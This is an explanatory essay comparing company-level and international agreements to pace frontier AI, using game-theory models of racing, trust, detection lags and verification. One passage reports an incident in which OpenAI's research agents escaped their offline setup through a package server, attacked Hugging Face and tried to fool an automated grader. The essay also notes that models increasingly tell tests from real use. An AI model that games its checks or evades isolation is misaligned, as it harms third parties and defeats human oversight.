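# Coordinating to slow frontier AI: agreements between companies compared with agreements between countries

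## What pacing means and who would have to agree

In AI debates, pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced models become more capable, without stopping their development. During 2026 the idea spread from campaigners and academics to the companies that build those models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for it, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said it might become necessary. The usual condition was that rivals slow down too, since a company that slows alone may lose its position to one of them. Some of those rivals are American companies under the same laws and courts, but others are in China and could hardly join a binding slowdown without the Chinese government's involvement.

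### Who builds frontier models

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In late 2026 the American ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI. The Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek, are some months behind them.

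Which AI company is ahead depends on the measure used. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those two companies had the top five models, and Google's best model scored 50. The best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, though Moonshot had not yet put the weights online. The order was different on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' blind votes. In the third week of November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the ranking, Google held the first three places, Meta was fourth, Anthropic's newest model was seventh and the best Chinese model was 22nd. Users' preferences are a poor guide to the capabilities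 that cause alarm. Still, companies that cannot agree on who is ahead will find it harder to agree on a slowdown that preserves everyone's position.

Making such a model takes months. The developer first trains a neural network on a huge body of text and other data, adjusting the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the data well. In the next stage, post-training, the developer refines the model for particular kinds of work, often by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Both stages use compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. A developer's supply of compute depends on the number and quality of its chips and how long they run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from giving a model more compute when it answers, although bigger initial training runs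 still help. A cap on initial training alone would therefore miss much of the progress.

Before release, developers test models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards. The same report warns that reliable testing has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. But staff can use a model long before the public does, and some models are never released.

Much of the present worry is about that internal use, in which developers increasingly have their models write code and run experiments for the next model. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, so that each advance helps produce the next. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. That figure doesn't measure how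 much faster the research goes, because research involves more than writing code. But it explains why people inside the companies began to talk about speed as a danger in itself.

### Standards, pacing, pauses and bans

People who want AI to "slow down" can mean different things. The mildest proposal is a shared safety standard that requires every developer to pass certain tests, secure its models and report accidents. A developer that meets the standard may then go as fast as it likes. Pacing limits the speed itself, so even a developer with a perfect safety record has to wait, train with less compute, or refrain from using a new model to build the next one.

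A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, such as training models above a given capability, while a ban has no end date. The closest thing to a ban with wide support is a 2025 statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, whose *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) started the modern argument. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, which calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Even this prohibition could be lifted once those conditions were met, though nobody knows when that would be.

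In practice these categories overlap. A safety standard that takes three months to satisfy slows everybody by three months, and a short pause after every new model amounts to pacing. The labels still matter politically. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued in the next sentence for slowing down. This is consistent under the definitions above, since he wants development to continue at a lower speed, but a reader who treats "pause" and "pace" as synonyms will see a contradiction.

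### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essay

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer. If that could not happen quickly, they wanted governments to impose a pause. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that research in general, and products already on the market, could continue.

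No company paused. When the six months ended, Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, complained in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the companies admitted a pause might be needed but would not say when or how one might occur. The letter had specified a threshold and a duration but had given no company any assurance that the others would stop too.

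The companies' position shifted three years later in response to events. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. Axios reported that it was the first frontier developer to do so.

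In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a very hard test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running copies of several models, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had set the agents up to work separately and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they instead turned a software-package server on its network into a message board and reached the internet through the same server. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, counted 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack. The agents already had a way to fake the test's answers, and they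 were mostly trying to learn how the automated grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include the check they were trying to get around. Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on July 20, about a week after the attack peaked. The harm was small, and the incident does not show how a released model behaves, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products carry. But a leading developer had lost track of its own unreleased model, which is a problem for any agreement that relies on developers to report on themselves.

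On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted its part, employees of the competing laboratories published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier." They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress," and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option to pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

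*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the number of signers as 1,224. It also reproduces a count from the first evening of 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of the staff numbers on LinkedIn. The signers were a small but senior minority, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. SpaceX's AI staff were notably absent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as likely to be fatal, thought the wording much too soft. But the soft wording is also why so many could sign. Someone who considers a slowdown premature can still want the ability to slow down, so the signatures are evidence of support for building that ability rather than for using it.

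Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the Hugging Face agents worried him, less because of what they did than because of what a more capable group, equally out of control, could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation for that forecast, and it is best read as an informed insider's fear.

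His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some of that coordination is legally difficult. In the third, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify one. Altman and Musk soon expressed support for pacing in some form.

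Amodei also explained why he had thought little of the 2023 letter. He wrote that it was unclear then what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so studying their misbehavior was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that researchers can now study the dangerous behavior directly, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. The case for pacing depends on using the time this way, because a slowdown in which laboratories merely waited would do very little to make later models safer.

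### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI has a downside even if everyone complies. In his essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, as he believes, then a year's delay means the deaths of people whom an earlier cure would have saved. One can answer that a catastrophe would do far more harm, but that justifies a delay only if a catastrophe is reasonably likely and the delay makes it less likely.

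Many people doubt the first part. The most prominent is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. In July he told Axios that overreaction to "science fiction" fears could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive edge (*Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). In September, when CBS News asked him about slowing down and about China, he replied, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports his caveat that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe. He put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.

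Huang has an obvious interest here because fewer restrictions mean more chips sold, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out. Erik Gordon, a business professor whom Axios quotes, still thinks he is a sincere optimist. Huang, in turn, thinks the industry was talking up cybersecurity fears because it had security products to launch. None of this settles whether Huang is right, but zero is a very confident number. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) notes that a few weeks earlier he had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control, which seems to describe OpenAI in July.

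American laboratories and officials usually object that slowing down unilaterally would cede the frontier to China, a concern that an agreement binding China would address. Huang would still object to such an agreement, because he wants full speed whatever anyone else does.

Some people with no view on AI's dangers would also oppose a slowdown for financial reasons, since roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. Others distrust the agreement itself. Mowshowitz mentions, with little patience, critics who see even the groundwork for a deal as international tyranny. Their concern does deserve an answer, because a body strong enough to hold back every frontier developer would have a great deal of power, and somebody would have to keep it in check.

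### Companies and countries

If some slowdown is worth having, the parties could arrange it at two levels. A company-level agreement is coordination among developers in one country or in allied countries, with or without their governments. It involves perhaps five companies, whose leaders know one another and whose researchers move between them. An international agreement is coordination between governments that binds the developers under them. It has only two principal parties, the United States and China, but they are military rivals. These levels correspond to Amodei's second and third steps.

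Any such agreement, whether between companies or countries, faces the same few problems. The parties need incentives to keep it when defection (breaking it, openly or in secret, while others comply) would put them ahead. They also need to agree on exactly what to limit, what event starts the slowdown and what ends it. Companies need legal permission as well, because antitrust law restrains competitors from jointly holding back their products, an obstacle governments don't face with each other. The US government can compel an American company by law, but no court or police force can compel the US or Chinese government. Countries therefore have to rely on leverage, meaning what one side can offer or withhold, such as access to advanced chips. Both companies and countries also need a way to verify that the others have really slowed down, even though the work happens on computers inside private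 buildings.

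## Why rivals who fear the same risk still speed up

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. Two rivals can both want to go slower, know this about each other, and still go as fast as they can. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two explanations for this, which call for different kinds of agreement.

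### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to slow down or race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each developer, taking everything into account, including profit and the chance of a catastrophe. A's number comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
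| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down, and higher scores mean better outcomes. If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. In July, Axios described the companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma."

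Hassabis's answer doesn't fit that table, though. A player in a prisoner's dilemma who learned that the rival was about to slow down would race ahead. Someone who would slow down if the others did is in a stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but leave to chase a hare when they doubt each other.

| Stag hunt | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
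| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by slowing if B slows (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and by racing if B races (2 rather than 0). If both slow or both race, neither player can gain by changing course alone, so both outcomes are equilibria. Both players prefer the slow equilibrium, but if they start out racing, they can keep racing indefinitely.

In the prisoner's dilemma, reliable information about B does not restrain A. The agreement has to provide enforcement, through fines, court orders or lost contracts that make racing worse for A than slowing down. In the stag hunt, A will slow without any threat once it is confident enough that B will, so the agreement has to provide assurance, meaning good evidence of what the other side is doing. The stag hunt is the easier problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written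 when all three were at OpenAI, point out that any change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way round.

Executives' statements are weak evidence of which game their companies are in, because a company that meant to cheat would also say "I would slow if they did." The better evidence is how dangerous they think the work is. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm compares the rate at which further progress raises its profits with the chance that the same progress triggers a disaster that wipes out every firm's profits. Suppose another month of work would raise all of a company's future profits by 3% if its rival stood still, but by only 1% if the rival advanced as well. If that month carries a 4% chance of disaster, the company wants to stop provided the rival stops, which makes the game a stag hunt. At 2%, it would rather carry on alone, although both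 would be better off stopping, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.5%, the two companies would rather both race than both stop, and only outsiders who bear the risk would want to stop them.

What kind of agreement could work therefore depends partly on how dangerous developers think AI is, and on whether they all see the danger. If A faces the stag hunt and B, who is less worried, faces the prisoner's dilemma, then B races whatever A does, and A, who can see this, races too. One developer who shares Jensen Huang's low estimate of the risk is enough to make assurance useless for the rest.

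### How much trust it takes to slow down

In the stag hunt, let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will slow. Slowing gives A 4 if B slows and 0 if B races, so its expected payoff is 4p. Racing gives A 3 if B slows and 2 if B races, so its expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is at least as good as racing only if 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3.

With one rival, roughly the position of the United States and China, A needs a 2/3 chance that the rival slows. Five companies are in a harder position, because each has four rivals. If a single defector spoils the result for everyone, A needs a 2/3 chance that all four slow. If the four choose independently and each slows with probability q, then q⁴ must be at least 2/3, so each rival must be about 90% likely to slow.

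The calculation can overstate how sure a company must be of each rival. Companies watch the same incidents and one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and if the four rivals would all make the same choice, the requirement falls back to 67%. One defector also doesn't always ruin a slowdown. If four of the five leaders keep to it, they may still gain time, especially if the fifth is far behind. But the calculation also makes cooperation look easier than it is, because it treats q as a fixed fact about each rival. In reality, each rival is making the same calculation about the others. If B suspects that A is only 80% sure of C, B has a new reason to doubt A.

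Askell and colleagues put the condition in general form. Write a for the payoff when both cooperate, b for cooperating alone, c for defecting alone and d for mutual defection. A player should cooperate if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

From this they read off five factors that favor cooperation:

- High trust: a larger p.
- Shared upside: a larger a.
- Low exposure: a larger b, so that a developer who slows alone loses less.
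- Low advantage: a smaller c, so that racing past a slower rival gains less.
- Shared downside: a smaller d, so that a race is worse for everyone in it.

In the stag hunt above, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the helpful direction lowers the trust required from 67% to 50%. A negotiator who can't make rivals trust each other can therefore try to change the payoffs instead, for example by securing a guarantee that whoever slows first won't lose government contracts for it. Lowering the payoff from cheating also makes a rival easier to trust.

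Between American companies, exposure and advantage are the easiest factors to change, because the government can compensate a company that slows down and fine one that doesn't. Nobody can do that to the United States and China, but the two countries may share a large downside, which could motivate them to cooperate if both governments believe in it. According to Askell and colleagues, cooperation is harder at either level when competitors are close, because a small burst of speed is then enough to take the lead.

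Their paper is about whether companies take enough care, not how fast they go, and they admit that sorting all conduct into "cooperate" and "defect" is crude. A company can slow down by a third, or believe that it is complying when it isn't. They also warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can be self-fulfilling, which is a fair warning about every model here.

### Cheating when discovery takes time

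Real developers choose again every month and can respond to each other's moves, which gives them a reason for restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers have agreed to slow down, and each will return to racing permanently once it discovers that the other has cheated. In each period, a developer gets R if both comply, T if it cheats while the other complies, and P if both race. A payoff one period from now is worth δ times as much as the same payoff today, where δ is between 0 and 1. Cheating takes k periods to discover.

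Keeping the agreement forever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A cheat collects T for k periods and P ever after, which adds up to [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k. Rearranged, this gives

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what cheating gains in each period before discovery, and the denominator is how much the cheater's payoff per period falls afterward. In the prisoner's dilemma above, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so the right-hand side is 0.5. If discovery takes one period, δ has to be at least 0.5, a threshold most organizations would meet. If it takes four periods, δ has to be at least 0.84.

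δ is only partly a matter of patience. It also contains the chance that the game will still be going on next period, and this is where a winner-take-all finish does its damage. Take a developer who values next month at 99% of this month. With no finish in sight, that developer will keep the agreement even if cheating would go unnoticed for 68 months. Now add a 10% chance each month that somebody crosses a line after which the winner keeps everything and nobody can retaliate. δ drops to 0.99 × 0.9, about 0.89, and the longest tolerable lag is six months. At a 20% monthly chance it is two. The real effect is probably worse, because a cheat may also be the one who crosses the line, which raises T.

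Recursive self-improvement could create a finish line. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that developers play only once. People who expect the decisive period to be short have the strongest reason to want an agreement, but by this logic they also have the most reason to fear that it won't hold.

An American company that catches another cheating can speed up, complain or sue. A government can also withhold things the cheater needs, such as advanced chips, which lowers P. If P falls from 1 to −3, the right-hand side falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and with a lag of four periods the required δ falls from 0.84 to 0.71.

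The formula leaves out false alarms, in which an innocent party is suspected of cheating. Real monitoring will produce some, and a pact in which one alarm means racing forever wouldn't last long. Citing Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games, Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop a single mistake from setting off a spiral of distrust. But forgiveness also reduces the penalty for deliberate cheating.

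*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the closest published work to this calculation. It models two firms that can each advance at any speed from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge advances on its own at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of the safety level, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Each firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

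In the model, a single number, the effective hazard, measures the danger of racing. When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. When it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a race in which both firms always go at full speed is not. Between those values, pacing and racing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader who tries slowing down while the rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. That small difference is enough to keep the race going.

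The two economists then assume that each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, as when a company uses a model internally long before releasing it. A firm that cheats by running at full speed for a lag of length L gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react, so with g = ½ a six-month lag gives a three-month lead. In most of the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is below some maximum, which depends heavily on the danger. For a constant hazard, with the values above and a discount rate of 3, their formula gives a maximum lag about four times as long at a hazard of 0.8 as at 0.6. They conclude that embedded evaluators who report internal progress would help by shortening the lag.

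The paper suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, the middle range, in which both outcomes are possible, should be wider for countries than for companies. Its width is (1 − g)β, where β is the harm that one side's progress does to the other. Companies that advance together may both get richer, whereas much of what one military rival gains the other loses, so β is large between military rivals. More of the possible cases then fall in the range where each side would slow if it trusted the other. A weakness of the model for both companies and countries is that safety knowledge improves at the same speed whatever anyone does, so a slowdown looks just as good even if nobody uses it for safety research.

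Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can even do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is irreversible, each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. When detection is slow, waiting for proof is too risky, so the two may stop on an agreed date. When detection is faster, a firm loses little by continuing until it sees the other stop, and if both do this, neither stops. A firm does better to stop first and trust its rival to follow only when detection is faster still. An agreement that relied on moderately good monitoring would therefore benefit from specifying who stops first, or from having the parties slow down in small matched steps.

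### More racers, and one prize

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

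Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the reduction also makes disaster slightly more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n. The gain and the added risk balance when the level of safety is s = μ/(en), so this is the equilibrium (or full safety, if the formula gives more than 1). The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero at full safety.

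When μ (how much ability counts relative to recklessness) and e (the enmity between teams) both equal 1, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams 80% of the time. Halving enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. A larger μ always lowers the risk.

The danger here depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so companies and countries can be roughly compared. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two states with an enmity of 1. American developers are less hostile to each other, but their greater number could cancel that advantage. Nobody has measured enmity on this scale, so the comparison shows only that neither companies nor countries are safer by definition.

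Surprisingly, disaster is more likely when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing, even about their own. If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows (the gap to the second team, divided by e). For two teams at μ = 1 and e = 1, this raises the chance of disaster from 50% under complete ignorance to 67%. The risk is also higher than under complete ignorance if each team knows only its own capability. More teams generally mean more danger, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut safety to compete and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

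This can be consistent with the finding that transparency helps restraint, because the two results involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams see how strong their rivals are, then each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. In the detection models, firms learn what a rival is doing and can respond. Ideally, monitoring under an agreement would prove that a company has kept to a limit without showing how good its models are, but in practice proving the first tends to reveal the second.

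The idea that the race will have a single winner is also a strong assumption. Several companies now sell similar products side by side, so the assumption fits them only if one company reaches a point that ends the competition. It fits states better if powerful AI would settle the military balance at once, but that is equally unproven.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how long three labs would take to go from AI that automates the engineering of new models to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In his model, racing labs take 18 months. They would take 69 months if one rule set the same, lower share of computing power for capability research at every lab. The labs go too fast because each wants the commercial prize for arriving first and each bears only part of the extra danger that its speed creates. Averaged over the two ways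 of separating these causes, the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between the two cases if racing carries a 75% risk, and 44% if it carries a 25% risk.

Those months come from assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs devote half their compute to research. The model therefore shows how fierce the contest would have to be to produce a race like the one in the scenario, but it isn't evidence that the real contest is that fierce.

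Its comparisons between policies are more useful. One lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. A safety standard without a speed limit is also much less effective. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its compute on safety research reduces the risk from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% under the common rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in theory they would all slow to the coordinated pace. But publication would also give the findings to foreign competitors, which could make the international race closer.

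The results of these models depend heavily on who suffers from an accident. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a reckless company risks a setback only if it wins, and the loser keeps its earnings however unsafe its work was. Unsafe work also earns more in every round. Lawsuits and failed products are similar in that they mostly hurt the company responsible. A lost war or an AI beyond human control would hurt everyone, so one might expect everyone to be careful.

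*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, players under some conditions race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is." This could happen because, if B is going to build the dangerous system anyway, A suffers the catastrophe whether or not it joins in, so only the prize for coming first affects A's decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the size of the catastrophe still matters because a firm that stops can cause its rival to stop too. Much of the disagreement among theorists is therefore about whether one developer's restraint changes what the others do. A developer who thinks it won't has no reason to hold back, however much it fears the catastrophe.

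### Do governments face a trust dilemma?

Some American strategists see China as that kind of unstoppable rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against this view while granting the two assumptions on which the case for an American race depends. The first is that artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

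If both are true, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous for the racer. A nuclear-armed rival that expected its deterrent to become worthless might attack the data centers before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's military would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control, and haste makes an escape more likely. Even a perfectly obedient system would give whoever ran it enough power to end democracy in their own country. A rational state would therefore prefer that nobody race, and would race only if it expected the other to. This is the stag hunt again, which they call a trust dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

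In Katzke and Futerman's example, a player gets 10 if both slow down, 2 if it alone races, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone slows down. (These figures assume that their table lists the second player's payoff first, as their argument requires.) Slowing down is at least as good as racing if the chance that the other player slows down is at least 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

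But the figure of 1/9 depends on the choice of the number 10. Elsewhere Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that is 90% confident it could control a superintelligence and sees a 20% chance of China building one if America doesn't. They concede that this United States would go ahead, because it would be accepting a 10% chance of disaster instead of a 20% chance. It would have to be at least 90% sure of Chinese restraint before it held back. In general, the trust a state needs in this example is one minus its own estimate of the danger, so a government that put the risk of losing control at 50% would need to be only 50% sure of its rival's restraint. Their conclusion holds for governments that already fear losing control, but much less well for governments confident they could keep it.

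Katzke and Futerman are more convincing on what an agreement between states has to contain. They argue that when survival is at stake, no realistic promise or penalty could change a state's payoffs enough to matter, so the agreement has to assure each state, through verification, that the others are complying. They cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable for superintelligence because the necessary data centers are huge and visible from outside, but they admit that verification would be harder if training were spread over many sites or used much more efficient methods.

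The argument applies only partly to companies. No company expects a competitor to conquer it, so the fear of losing control remains but the fear of attack does not. If companies do face a prisoner's dilemma, a government can enforce an agreement between them, whereas nobody can do this for governments.

### A government can promise only what its companies will do

When the American government offers China a slowdown, it is promising that the five companies that train frontier models will slow down, since it trains none itself. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain both with a foreign government and with their own legislature, industries and voters. A deal is possible only if it falls within what both home audiences would accept, a range Putnam called the win-set.

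He also distinguished voluntary defection, when a government decides to cheat, from involuntary defection, when it signs in good faith but can't deliver, perhaps because the legislature won't ratify or an industry won't obey. The two can look identical to the other side.

If China needs to be two-thirds sure that no American developer will cheat, then by the earlier arithmetic each of the five companies has to be 92% likely to comply, assuming they act independently. If China also sees a 10% chance that the US government is insincere, each company has to be 94% likely to comply to reach the same confidence. The same calculation applies to American confidence in China, which has several developers of its own. An agreement between the two governments is therefore harder than a two-player game, because it also depends on whether each company complies. Anything that binds American developers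 to one another, whether a contract or a statute, makes Washington's promises more credible abroad.

An agreement between companies and an agreement between countries would each be easier to reach if the other already existed, so whichever comes first will be harder to negotiate. An American company deciding whether to slow down along with its four domestic rivals has to consider what Chinese developers will do in the meantime. A domestic pact becomes less attractive as those developers catch up, and how quickly that happens depends on the size of the American lead. A deal with the Chinese government would remove much of that worry and make some reluctant companies willing to slow down.

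Putnam observed that a government's weakness at home can help it negotiate abroad. A negotiator who can truthfully say that the companies would never accept a stricter limit may get better terms. A government may therefore not rush to take full control of its developers, even though that control would make its promises more credible.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that AI agents, a level below the companies, can also break agreements. If an agreement had forbidden what OpenAI's agents did without the company's knowledge, OpenAI would have broken it unintentionally, and so would the United States if it were a party.

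## What an agreement would limit, and what would start and end it

Rivals can't reassure or punish one another until they agree on what counts as slowing down. The 2023 pause letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but it didn't specify how to measure that or who would decide whether a particular model exceeded the threshold. A binding agreement between companies or governments would need to specify both, along with what would trigger the slowdown and what condition would have to be met before development resumed.

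Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic's in-house research group, the Anthropic Institute, set out conditions for a pause in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement. They write that a meaningful slowdown or pause would require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped, and they would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause alongside the others if the means of verification existed. A company could pause alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark think this would mostly change who was in the lead.

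They list the terms without specifying any of them, so a reader can't tell what test result would make Anthropic stop. They also require several countries to take part, which is a high bar. Under a literal reading, a pact among the five American developers wouldn't meet it.

"The same conditions" can also treat the parties very differently. Under a shared ceiling on capability, the leader stops first and everyone else keeps going until they catch up. If all stop on the same date, the gaps between them stay as they are. If each may use at most a fifth of its compute for research, the company with the most chips still does the most research. Every developer and every government will have a preferred rule. The United States, for example, would lose its lead under a shared ceiling.

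### What to limit

The simplest limit is a cap on the compute used in any one training run. It slows the growth of the largest models and leaves developers free to sell, study and improve the models they already have. That freedom weakens the cap, because so much progress now comes from improving models after the initial training run. Developers can also run many small experiments to find methods that produce a better model with the same amount of compute.

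A cap on all research compute is harder to get around because it also covers small experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers some support for such a cap. It measures progress by the length of tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take people. In its model, if compute for experiments and training grows half as fast, so does task length. But the model assumes away the case that most worries advocates of pacing, in which software improves itself without more compute.

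*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that from January 2027 developers spend at most 15% of their compute on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway AI-driven progress, by a year. In a milder example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The company can sell that extra service, so this limit costs it less than leaving chips idle.

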